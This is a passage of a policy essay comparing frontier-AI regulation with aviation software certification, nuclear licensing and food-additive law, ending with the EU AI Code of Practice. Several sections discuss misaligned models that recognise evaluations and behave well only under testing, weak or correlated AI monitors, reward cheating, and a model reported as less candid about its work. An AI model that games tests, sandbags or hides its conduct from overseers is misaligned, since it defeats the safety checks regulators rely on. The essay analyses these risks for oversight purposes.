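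Specialists already knew about this weakness. Daniels wrote in 2014 that in most recorded incidents the software had correctly carried out requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation, as when a Lufthansa A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. Rushby had identified the step from the aircraft's safety analysis to its software requirements as the main vulnerability. One can still say after the 737 MAX that no airliner has crashed because its software departed from its requirements, but this is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the requirements themselves can be unsafe.

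Learning from accidents was also too slow. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded it after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

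### Adapting the process to machine learning

DO-178C assumes that people write down what the software should do and that each line of code serves some requirement. Neither is true of a neural network, because engineers specify its task largely through examples and its behaviour depends on numbers that nobody wrote. Structural coverage is also of little use, because the code that runs a network has so few branches that a handful of tests can exercise all of it without revealing what the network has learned.

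The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on a replacement for these parts of the process. It published a first regulatory proposal on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal is meant to prepare the industry for two levels of AI: systems that assist a person and systems that work with one (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). It builds on EASA's earlier guidance for such applications (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, terms of reference).

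Under EASA's approach, developers first define the conditions in which the system will operate. They then show that their data represent those conditions, document the training, and test the trained model on data it has not seen. Finally, they check that the version installed on the aircraft still behaves like the one they tested. The developers of a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, for example, would have to list the kinds of runway, weather and light it must handle, and show that they have enough pictures of, say, a wet runway at dusk. If they have no pictures of runways in snow, the system shouldn't be used in snow. A reviewer can inspect all of this without understanding how the network recognises a runway.

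The work is unfinished. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, and that it also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In September 2026, EASA presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, including a proposed new issue of its guidance (EASA, 2026).

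This is a promising way to certify narrow tools, but much of it depends on knowing where the tool will operate. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list the conditions of use as the developer of a runway detector can, because users decide what to do with the model.

### Thirty million clean trials

Suppose a licensing authority wanted to limit serious misbehaviour by a frontier model, such as breaking into another company's computers, to one act in 10 million tasks. This limit is not especially strict, since a model that handles a million tasks a day could still commit one such act every ten days on average. To show that the model met the limit, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a serious act, by the 3-over-rate rule.

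Running that many trials is possible here, unlike in aviation. If each trial takes ten minutes and the developer runs 10,000 copies of the model at once, they will finish in about three weeks. Littlewood and Strigini noted that by 2011 fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible for ordinary software too, and that the doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

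Both doubts apply to AI. People can't read 30 million transcripts, so another model has to do most of the judging. If it misses half of the serious acts, a clean result supports a limit of only one in 5 million. If it also raises a false alarm once in 10,000 trials, people have to read 3,000 transcripts. If it resembles the model it judges, the two may make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

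The trials also have to be representative of real use, and evaluation awareness undermines that here as it did for Alder's tests. Suppose the model recognises 40% of the trials as tests, at random. The developer could discard those and still have 18 million, enough for a limit of one in 6 million. But the model is most likely to recognise the trials that offer a chance to do serious harm. If a misaligned model behaves well in all of those, the developer would learn no more about its conduct in such situations from 300 million trials than from 30 million. Flight software doesn't behave better because somebody is testing it, though it too may meet conditions that its testers didn't think of.

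### What an AI process standard could inspect

An authority that gave up on measuring the rate could instead inspect how the developer works. An AI counterpart to DO-178C might cover at least four areas:

- Training data: where the data came from, what the developer removed, and whether they include descriptions of the tests that the model will later face.
- Reward design: which behaviour the training rewarded, how often the model earned rewards by cheating, and what the developer changed when it found out.
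- Incident handling: whether staff record and investigate misbehaviour, whether they find its cause or merely train the symptom away, and whether the authority hears about it.
- Internal use: what the model can reach inside the company before release, who monitors it, and who can shut it down.

Inspectors could check most of this today if an audit law gave them access. Parts of it overlap with the training guidelines OpenAI proposed in September 2026. Some aviation practices would carry over almost unchanged. For instance, someone other than the author could review each reward function, and the developer could keep a record linking every known kind of misbehaviour to a change in training and a test of that change. The authority could also learn from the 737 MAX and decide for itself how dangerous a failure would be, since the amount of scrutiny depends on that decision.

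Such a standard would lack aviation's track record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far past success justifies trust in a method. If a process has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten aligned models in a row, that is 11/12, or about 92%. To reach 99.9%, the developer would need 998 successes. The formula also assumes that every product came from the same process, but AI developers change their training methods with almost every model. A more basic problem is that nobody can count the successes, because people cannot see whether an earlier model was aligned in the way they can see whether an aircraft has crashed.

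Rushby's inequality shows how much assurance would have to come from the development process. Suppose the developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, which would support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 tasks. To support a rate of one in 10 million, the developer would also have to show, from how the model was built, that the chance of it being misaligned at all is at most one in 1,000. No developer has evidence for that. The calculation also assumes that trials would expose a misaligned model at the same rate as real use, which is doubtful because models may recognise that they are being tested.

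There are still good reasons to inspect the process. A standard gives regulators something definite to enforce, and it lets companies learn from each other's mistakes. Rushby argues that a standard can also provide more collective support than a safety case that one company writes alone. He cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found its safety case worthless. Many of the inspections would be useful even if they revealed nothing about alignment, because weak monitoring and unreported incidents are dangerous regardless.

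The objection is that people may read more into a certificate than the process can support. Standards change slowly, which suits aircraft whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart but not models that developers replace within months. A company can also satisfy every item on a list that leaves out what matters. The unsafe requirement in the flight software was at least written down, so a reviewer could in principle have questioned it, but alignment has no such specification to review.

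An authority could require process certification before release without treating it as proof of alignment, but it would then have to limit what depends on the model being aligned. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. For an AI model, the equivalent would be restrictions that hold even if the model is misaligned, such as physically disconnecting it from a network or requiring a person's signature for a payment. Rushby recommends simple monitors for aircraft partly because they are easier to get right than the systems they monitor. Such safeguards, like OpenAI's isolation of its models during research, work best where the developer controls the model's surroundings.

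## Two American laws that demanded proof nobody had: California's reactors and the Delaney clause

Aviation regulators could not measure a failure rate of one in a billion, but they were free to accept other evidence. Two American laws set a condition that nobody could meet and left regulators no room to relax it. A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until there is an approved way to dispose of their waste, and no plant has qualified. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned food additives that cause cancer. Congress later suspended the ban for one popular product and lifted it for pesticide residues, but kept it for other additives.

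### What California asked for

Building a large power plant in California requires a certificate from the state's Energy Commission. A 1976 law bars the commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the federal government has approved it. This waste is mainly used reactor fuel, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. The law defines disposal as permanent, so keeping the fuel in pools beside the reactor does not count. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding. A companion provision sets a similar condition for plants that need their fuel reprocessed.

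No applicant can meet this condition alone. A utility could design a very safe reactor and still be refused, because the federal government is responsible for disposing of the waste. Here the law is more like the statement on superintelligence that Tegmark defended than like drug approval, since under that statement one developer's good evidence would not be enough.

LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* exempts four reactors that utilities were already building, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. In 2011 campaigners proposed an initiative to apply the same condition to those reactors, but it never reached the ballot.

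The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium. The majority agreed that safety was a federal matter but held that states could still decide whether they needed a plant and could afford it. The Court accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic, since without a disposal site, used fuel could fill the storage pools and force reactors to shut down, at a cost nobody could predict.

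The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the same evidence about waste as California but chose a different default. It continued to license reactors because it had decided that it could do so safely while somebody worked out a disposal method. The Court saw no conflict, because a federal licence permits a utility to build a plant but does not require it to.

### Fifty years without a finding

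The law worked as a ban without California ever having to turn down an application. Planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it filed notice that it intended to apply. Few companies would risk that much on the chance that a federal disposal method would arrive in time. In 1979, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, a federal district court found that the statute had imposed a "de facto moratorium". One of the plaintiffs was a nuclear engineer who had lost his job when a utility abandoned a proposed plant.

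The Energy Commission has still not made the finding, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a bill on the subject by the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources. The federal government was supposed to start collecting used fuel from commercial reactors by 1998, but its programme stalled and the fuel remains at the plants. Nobody has proposed a new nuclear plant in California since the law passed.

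The law was not the only reason for that. American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1979 and the late 2000s, even in states without such a law, because reactors had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. California also had other sources of power. Its utilities own more than a quarter of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, and import their share of its electricity. For the first few decades, then, the ban probably did Californians little harm.

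Several other states adopted similar restrictions and have since repealed or loosened them:

| State | Year | What changed | Main reasons supporters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Repealed the requirement for a federal disposal site | Lower carbon emissions, and a replacement for ageing plants |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Replaced permanent disposal with a plan for storing the waste | Jobs, and the decline of coal |
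| Montana | 2021 | Repealed a 1978 ballot measure that gave voters a veto over each plant | Replacing coal plants with small reactors |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Repealed a ban tied to a national disposal site | Economic development as coal declined |
| Connecticut | 2022 | Exempted the site of its existing Millstone plant | Climate targets |
| Illinois | 2023 and 2026 | Allowed small reactors, then large ones | Clean-energy targets, then growing demand for power |

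These states changed their laws because they had come to want reactors more or worry about the waste less, not because anyone had solved the disposal problem. Kentucky's change is the closest to what the FDA did with surrogate endpoints, since Kentucky still requires evidence about waste but accepts a kind that an applicant can produce. Repeal did not start a building boom, and Wisconsin had no new reactor ten years after its repeal.

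### California in 2026

Between 2007 and early 2026, seven bills to repeal or narrow California's moratorium failed in the Natural Resources Committee or died there without a hearing. In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced another, AB 2647, which would have exempted advanced reactors. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) describes these as next-generation designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. According to Nuclear News's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026), the exemption would effectively end the moratorium.

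Days before the committee's hearing in April, Calderon turned the bill into a request for a study, and the committee passed it by 11 votes to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom's signature was announced on 30 September. The law leaves the moratorium unchanged. The Energy Commission now has until 1 January 2028 to assess whether new nuclear plants could help meet the state's needs at a reasonable cost, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026).

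The law also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the moratorium. According to a statement by Calderon that the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications quotes in *AB 2647* (2026), the agencies had left nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a clean grid because of the ban. If so, the ban had also discouraged the state from finding out what it was giving up by not building reactors.

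Lawmakers reconsidered mainly because of the climate. California wants all its electricity to come from clean sources by 2045, and Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that legislators now worry much more about missing that goal than about used fuel. Data centres are a smaller reason. They use about 1,000 megawatts in California today and may use 4,500 by 2040, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Sweeping Data Center Energy Laws* (2026). That increase is more than the roughly 2,160 megawatts Diablo Canyon can produce, but it is small compared with the almost 60,000 megawatts of new capacity that state planners already expected to need by 2035. They planned to get that capacity from solar, wind, batteries and other sources without new reactors, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026),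 which also gives the 60,000 figure. Much of it would not run around the clock, which is the main argument for adding nuclear power.

Opponents of the original bill replied that geothermal power and batteries could fill the gap. They also cited the $32 billion cost of nuclear projects such as the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that opponents also argued California should not open itself to reactors while the Trump administration is weakening federal safety oversight. That is a safety argument, but the law survived in 1983 because California had defended it on economic grounds.

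Diablo Canyon is due to close by 2030. A proposal to keep it open longer never reached Newsom's desk in 2026 (California Political Review, *Newsom’s signing saga is over*, 2026), so the decision falls to the next governor.

### The Delaney clause

Congress added the Delaney clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, to a 1958 law on food additives. Under the law's general rule, regulators judged whether a manufacturer had shown with reasonable certainty that an additive would do no harm in its intended use. The clause removed that judgement for cancer. No additive could count as safe, at any dose, if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal".

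The Delaney clause did not affect additives that had never caused a tumour, so it banned far less than California's law did. But after one sound test found that an additive caused cancer in rats, its manufacturer had no way to keep it on the market. Scientists in 1958 had no accepted way to supply the missing proof that a substance which causes cancer in large amounts is harmless in small ones.

Around 1958 chemists could typically detect a contaminant at about one part per million, and by the 1990s they could detect some at one part per trillion, a millionth as much. Food that had always contained a few parts per billion of a carcinogen could now break the law, although it was no more dangerous than before. Laboratories also tested many more chemicals at high doses, and about half of those tested in both rats and mice caused tumours.

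Meanwhile toxicologists developed a way to estimate the risk from small doses. Suppose rats that eat 50 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight every day develop tumours 20 percentage points more often than untreated rats. If the risk is proportional to the dose, each milligram per kilogram adds 0.2/50 = 0.004. A person who eats 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day then has an added lifetime risk of 0.004 × 0.0001, or 1 in 2.5 million. Regulators often treated a risk below one in a million as negligible. Nobody can confirm directly that a risk is that low, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 3 million rats without a single tumour. The estimate relies on the assumptions that rats resemble people and that risk is proportional to dose. Regulators accepted the second because they thought it more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it.

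The FDA tried to use such estimates to approve two cosmetic dyes, which fell under a version of the Delaney clause for colour additives. It put the lifetime cancer risk from one of them, Orange No. 17, at no more than 1 in 19 billion. At that risk, exposing every American in the 1980s would have been expected to cause about 0.01 cancers. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against the agency because Congress had made no exception for tiny risks.

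### Saccharin and pesticides

The government first used the clause against a popular product in 1969, when it banned the sweetener cyclamate after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. Cyclamate is still illegal in American food. After the ban, food companies could sweeten their diet products with saccharin alone.

In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin too. A Canadian study had found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin, a dose that commentators compared to drinking about 800 cans of diet soda a day. This time the United States had no other approved artificial sweetener, and diabetics and dieters protested alongside the industry. In November Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, required a warning label and asked for more research. It kept renewing the suspension until the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. Research that Congress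 could not have known about in 1977 later supported its decision, indicating that saccharin causes these tumours by a mechanism specific to rats, and the warning label disappeared in 2000.

The clause applied to pesticides less directly. On raw crops, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. But if processing concentrated the residue, as when a factory turns tomatoes into paste, the law treated it as a food additive and the clause applied. A farmer could legally sell a tomato with a residue that was illegal in the paste. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox". It warned that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk off the market while more dangerous old ones stayed in use. It estimated that applying a negligible-risk limit to both raw and processed food would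 remove about 98% of the cancer risk from the 28 pesticides it studied.

The EPA adopted a version of this idea in 1988 and let four pesticides stay in processed food because their risks were negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court struck the policy down. The judges held that the clause allowed no such exception and that only Congress could change it. The EPA then faced having to withdraw permission for dozens of pesticide uses.

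Congress changed the law in August 1996, with no votes against it in the House. The Food Quality Protection Act took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. The new standard was weaker on cancer in processed food but stricter in other ways. It also covered raw crops, counted exposure from food, water and household use together, and normally added a tenfold safety margin for children. The EPA had to review more than 9,000 existing limits within ten years. Farmers and manufacturers got rid of the zero-risk rule, and environmental groups got better protection for children, so both sides had reason to support the bill.

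The clause still applies to other additives. In 2018 the FDA withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings after campaigners petitioned it, although it thought they posed no risk to the public as people used them. In January 2025 it withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food and gave manufacturers two years to replace it. The FDA had banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 on the same kind of evidence from rats, so it took another 35 years to apply the supposedly automatic rule to food.

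### When a strict rule survives

The two sweeteners are the most informative comparison, because the law was the same and the evidence was similar. Cyclamate had a substitute on sale and its ban lasted, whereas saccharin had none and its ban failed. The flavourings and Red No. 3 also fit this pattern, since food companies could switch to other ingredients. So does California, which could use gas, hydroelectric and imported power, and later solar, instead of new reactors.

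It also helped that the cost was spread thinly. If doing without new reactors cost California $400 million a year, an invented figure, that would be about $10 for each resident, and hardly anyone would connect it with a law from 1976. Nobody misses a particular plant that was never built, whereas saccharin's users knew what they were about to lose and growers could name the pesticides they relied on.

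The laws also gave outside competitors no advantage in the markets they covered. A foreign food company has to obey the same rules on additives when it sells in the United States. A power company in Nevada could not take over Pacific Gas & Electric's customers by building a reactor. Industries that buy the electricity are less protected. Technology groups warned in 2026 that data centres might go elsewhere if California made power too expensive or restricted it too much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers reach deal in high-stakes fight over regulating data centers* (2026).

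These are only a handful of cases, and a different selection might suggest other conditions. Inertia probably helped California's law too. Under that law nothing gets built by default, so opponents of nuclear power only had to stop bills in one committee, whereas under the Delaney clause an agency had to take a product away from people who were using it.

A strict rule on AI might last, in part because people would have substitutes for the models it blocked. A rule for new frontier models could leave existing ones on the market, as California spared Diablo Canyon, and people could keep using those models and narrower tools for most of their work. The people who lost out would largely be those who would have benefited from a model they had never tried, and they are unlikely to protest. The developers would protest, but California's utilities were also rich and well organised and still lost.

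However, an older model is a poor substitute where the newest capabilities matter most, such as in finding software flaws before attackers do, and the gap would widen each year the rule remained in force. A few developers would also bear a large and very visible loss because they have invested so much in the next model.

The condition about competition is the hardest to meet. Congress could require a licence from every developer that sells to Americans, wherever it is based, much as it does for food. That would protect American companies in their home market, except from foreign models that people can download. It would not stop a foreign government from using a more capable model for its army or its own research. Supporters of a strict rule can answer that a country gains nothing by being first to release a model it can't control. This is true if the model is misaligned, but a rival government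 that doubts the danger will still see an advantage in releasing it. Without an agreement among the main countries that develop AI, a strict rule would probably last only until a rival seemed to be pulling ahead.

Congress would then need a replacement. In 1996 it could adopt "reasonable certainty of no harm" because toxicologists already had an agreed, if uncertain, way to estimate human risk from tumours in rats. An AI law could borrow the phrase, but regulators have no comparable calculation for frontier models, so they would have to decide for themselves what it meant.

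## Duties tied to the state of the art: the Kalkar reactor and the EU's AI code

Unlike the Delaney clause and California's reactor law, which each fixed a condition in the statute, German nuclear law used a condition that changed as knowledge advanced. A reactor builder could get a licence only by taking the precautions necessary under the science and technology of the day. The European Union has adopted a state-of-the-art clause of this kind for frontier models. With such a clause, the legislature does not have to predict what evidence will exist in ten years. In 1978, Germany's Constitutional Court dealt with the hard case, in which science calls for a precaution that nobody knows how to take.

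### Three yardsticks

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder turns uranium that ordinary reactors cannot use into plutonium fuel. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected his claim, but a higher court in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia questioned the Atomic Energy Act itself. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeders than the Act contained, given the dangers of plutonium.

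The Federal Constitutional Court, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the act's open wording. It reasoned that authorities can tighten an open standard as they learn more, whereas rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". It distinguished three ways in which a law can refer to technical knowledge:

1. Under the "generally accepted rules of technology", the authority finds out what most practising engineers consider right. This is easy to apply but lags behind new developments.
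2. Under the "state of technology", the authority looks at the front of technical progress. A method can count even if few engineers have adopted it, so officials have to take a view on disputes among specialists.
3. Under the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act uses, the authority requires whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary.

Suppose that most plants have one emergency valve and a few new ones have two, of different designs. Scientists find that a strong earthquake could jam both, and nobody has managed to build a valve that would survive one. An applicant with one valve meets the accepted rules, and an applicant with two meets the state of technology. If the finding means that an earthquake-proof valve is necessary, neither applicant meets the state of science and technology.

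The court itself concluded that if engineers cannot yet build the necessary precaution, the authority may not grant the licence, because the precautions required are not limited to what is feasible today. Ernst Benda, the court's president, quoted the passage in a lecture printed in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht* (1981).

English translations use "state of the art" for two different standards. The English version of the Kalkar decision calls the middle standard the "state of the art", while *Constitution and Laws*, from the German environment ministry (BMUV), calls the strictest one the "state-of-the-art of science and technology". A reader who finds "state of the art" in an English text therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether a missing precaution blocks the licence.

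### The limit of practical reason

On its own, the rule on refusal could block every reactor, because somebody can always imagine an accident that no existing device would prevent. Benda conceded that if the standard is human knowledge itself, people can demand precautions that are unaffordable or impossible to build. The court therefore held that an authority may license a plant if, according to the state of science and technology, damage is practically ruled out. Uncertainties beyond this threshold of "practical reason" come from the limits of human knowledge, and everybody has to bear them. German lawyers call them the residual risk. The court wrote that insisting on absolute certainty would rule out almost all official approval of technology.

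The court set no numerical threshold, saying only that the more serious the harm would be, the less likely the accident must be. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, and an accident that kills 10 people were tolerable once in 1,000 years, one that kills 100,000 would be tolerable only once in 10 million years. The act leaves the executive to decide which risks to accept.

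Benda admitted that practical reason does not draw a sharp line, since applying it involves a value judgement, and that the decision did not say whether costs may count. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, thought costs must count, because safety rules that ignore economics can endanger the energy supply on which people's lives depend. He thought that demanding zero risk amounted to banning technology. But he also derived from the constitution the principle that the state may not admit new kinds of technology until their risks are sufficiently controllable, a principle Tegmark could accept as it stands.

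The court still used this framework in 2010, according to *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten, 2012), in a case about experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The complainant feared that the experiments would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. The court held that current science must practically exclude a disaster of "apocalyptic" size, but it turned the complaint away because she had not given a coherent account of how the experiments would cause one, and the size of the feared harm did not make up for that. A similar complaint about misaligned AI would have rested almost entirely on theory ten years ago, but the complainant could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, although experts still dispute how such an attack would lead to a catastrophe.

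Safety worries, politics and cost together ended the Kalkar project, without a formal finding under the strict standard that a necessary precaution was impossible to build. The builders had largely finished the reactor when one at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* recounts that North Rhine-Westphalia then ordered a new assessment of the plant's safety. The federal government instructed the state to go ahead with the licensing, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court sided with the federal government. By then the project had lost too much time and support, and its backers abandoned it in 1991 after spending about 7 billion Deutschmarks on a reactor that never operated.

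Germany later reversed its position on residual risk without much new science. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the country's reactors in stages by the end of 2022. An ethics commission had advised the government that the accident had not changed the risks of nuclear power, only how people perceived them. Kersten finds it odd that nuclear power was now too risky for Germany yet acceptable for up to another ten years. Practical reason was largely a political judgement. This doesn't make it arbitrary, but an AI law that borrowed the idea would leave the hardest question, how much residual risk to accept, to whoever applies the law.

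### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a licence. It imposes extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The burden is on the developer, but the default is release, because no official has to accept the evidence before a model goes on the market.

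A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it meets its duties in another adequate way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

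The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises that developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. This goes beyond best practice, which the glossary defines as the methods that developers themselves accept as best. A developer therefore cannot meet the standard just by copying its competitors. If a university group publishes a better test for deception that no company uses yet, the test could already be part of the state of the art.

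Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed must do roughly the following:

1. Write a safety framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept.
2. Identify and analyse the systemic risks, using its own evaluations and normally those of independent outsiders.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin.
4. Give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying the decision.

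The developer itself writes the acceptance criteria. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, and it must include at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers resemble the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI had already set for themselves. The developer must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. If it cannot find the risk acceptable, it must not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

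The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer has sent an interim version. There is no waiting period like the FDA's original 60 days, so millions of people may already be using the model when an official finds a flaw in the report's argument.

### Loss of control and "similarly safe" models

Developers must always consider loss of control, which the EU's AI Code defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists it among four risks they must manage by default, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code names misalignment as one possible source of loss of control, and its annexes list tendencies to look for, such as seeking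 power or resisting changes to the model's goals.

The Code therefore clearly covers misalignment, unlike most product safety law. It requires a developer to assess the risk and give reasons for deciding that the risk is acceptable, but not to show that the model is aligned. Once the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm, that decision has to rest on evidence like that in Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's system cards.

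A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must expect no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the two models that could raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light, up-to-date tests of the relevant dangers. A developer that meets these conditions may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

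This is a sensible exemption for a smaller or cheaper version of a known model. It is less suitable for alignment, where equal scores may mean only that the newer model is better at recognising the tests. OpenAI knew that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was less candid about its work. A claim that the newer model was similarly safe on loss of control ought therefore to fail, despite the similar scores. A developer that had tested less carefully would have known of fewer differences to explain.

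### Where the Code falls on the Kalkar scale

The German text of Article 55 translates "state of the art" as *Stand der Technik*, the German name of the middle yardstick, the state of technology. The translation doesn't settle which yardstick applies, because EU courts give terms in EU law their own meaning and the Code's definition goes further by including research. For methods, the Code's standard therefore lies somewhere between the state of technology and the state of science and technology.

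The Code's definition is still less strict than the Kalkar standard, because a method at the forefront of research is one that somebody already has. The Kalkar standard could require a precaution that did not yet exist, and could stop the project if it was unavailable.

The closest equivalent in the Code is the rule that a developer may not proceed unless it finds the risk acceptable. This rule can also stop a model when no adequate safeguard exists. However, the developer makes that decision and the Commission can object afterwards, whereas under German law a public authority decides, before the reactor runs, how much residual risk to accept.

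Suppose Alder wants to release a model so capable that Alder can no longer use an inability argument. It runs the best alignment tests, has outsiders repeat them, finds nothing serious and sets up monitoring. This satisfies the state of technology. Under the strict yardstick, an authority would first ask whether scientists consider verified alignment a necessary precaution. If they do, Alder gets no licence despite this work. If they think monitoring and restrictions are enough to rule out a catastrophe in practice, Alder can get a licence without verifying alignment. Scientists disagree about this, so officials would have to decide which scientists to believe.

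They would also have to decide what counts as residual risk. The court told citizens to bear only the uncertainty that remains after science has practically ruled out the harm. Even a small risk arguably doesn't qualify if the applicant itself describes it as not fully negligible, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Read this way, the Kalkar standard would have kept Opus 4 off the market in 2025, although few people think its release was a mistake.

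### Whether the duty is circular

The main objection to state-of-the-art clauses for AI is that they are circular. If no developer can verify alignment, verification is not part of the state of the art. A developer can therefore meet the duty by doing what the best developers do, without the public learning whether its model is aligned. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the best available safeguards reduce this to 4%. A developer that uses them complies, as it would if they reduced the chance to 0.004%, because the duty concerns effort rather than results.

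The companies that owe the duty also help define it. Benda saw the same problem in older industries, where expert committees' rulebooks largely determined the state of technology in practice and could freeze it. He wanted the law to regulate who sits on such committees and how they work. In AI, perhaps a dozen companies have the most capable models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. An outsider may invent a better method but be unable to show that it works on those models without the companies' help.

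A company could fill in every section of the safety framework that the Code requires and be no closer to an acceptable level of risk. METR (2025) published a template for this framework, with sections on risk tiers, acceptance decisions and similarly safe models, but said that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. This is weak evidence about the law, since METR also warned that the template might not fully comply, and nobody has shown that the AI Office would accept it.

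Defenders of the clause can reply that its requirements rise with the science. A developer whose tests met the duty in 2025 may fail it with the same tests in 2027, without parliament having to pass a new law. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push companies towards measurably safer practices. The chairs wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on new developments and to be able, in rare cases, to update the Code with immediate effect. Such guidance and updates would matter because a company will seldom volunteer that a more expensive test has become standard.

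But better methods do not guarantee better knowledge, because the models improve too. Suppose the best test in 2025 catches 80% of misaligned models. By 2027 researchers have a test that would catch 90% of the 2025 models but only 50% of the new ones, which more often detect that they are being tested. The state of the art has improved and every developer has kept up with it, yet the share of misaligned models that pass has risen from 20% to 50%. OpenAI's trouble with monitoring Astra's reasoning suggests that this can happen with AI, whereas in nuclear engineering a new reactor did not make the old instruments less reliable.

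A better reply is that the Code's wording is not circular, because the developer must use the best methods and must also find the remaining risk acceptable. In the disaster example, a developer that had reduced the risk to 4% would have met its duty on methods but would still have to stop, unless it was willing to defend 4% as acceptable.

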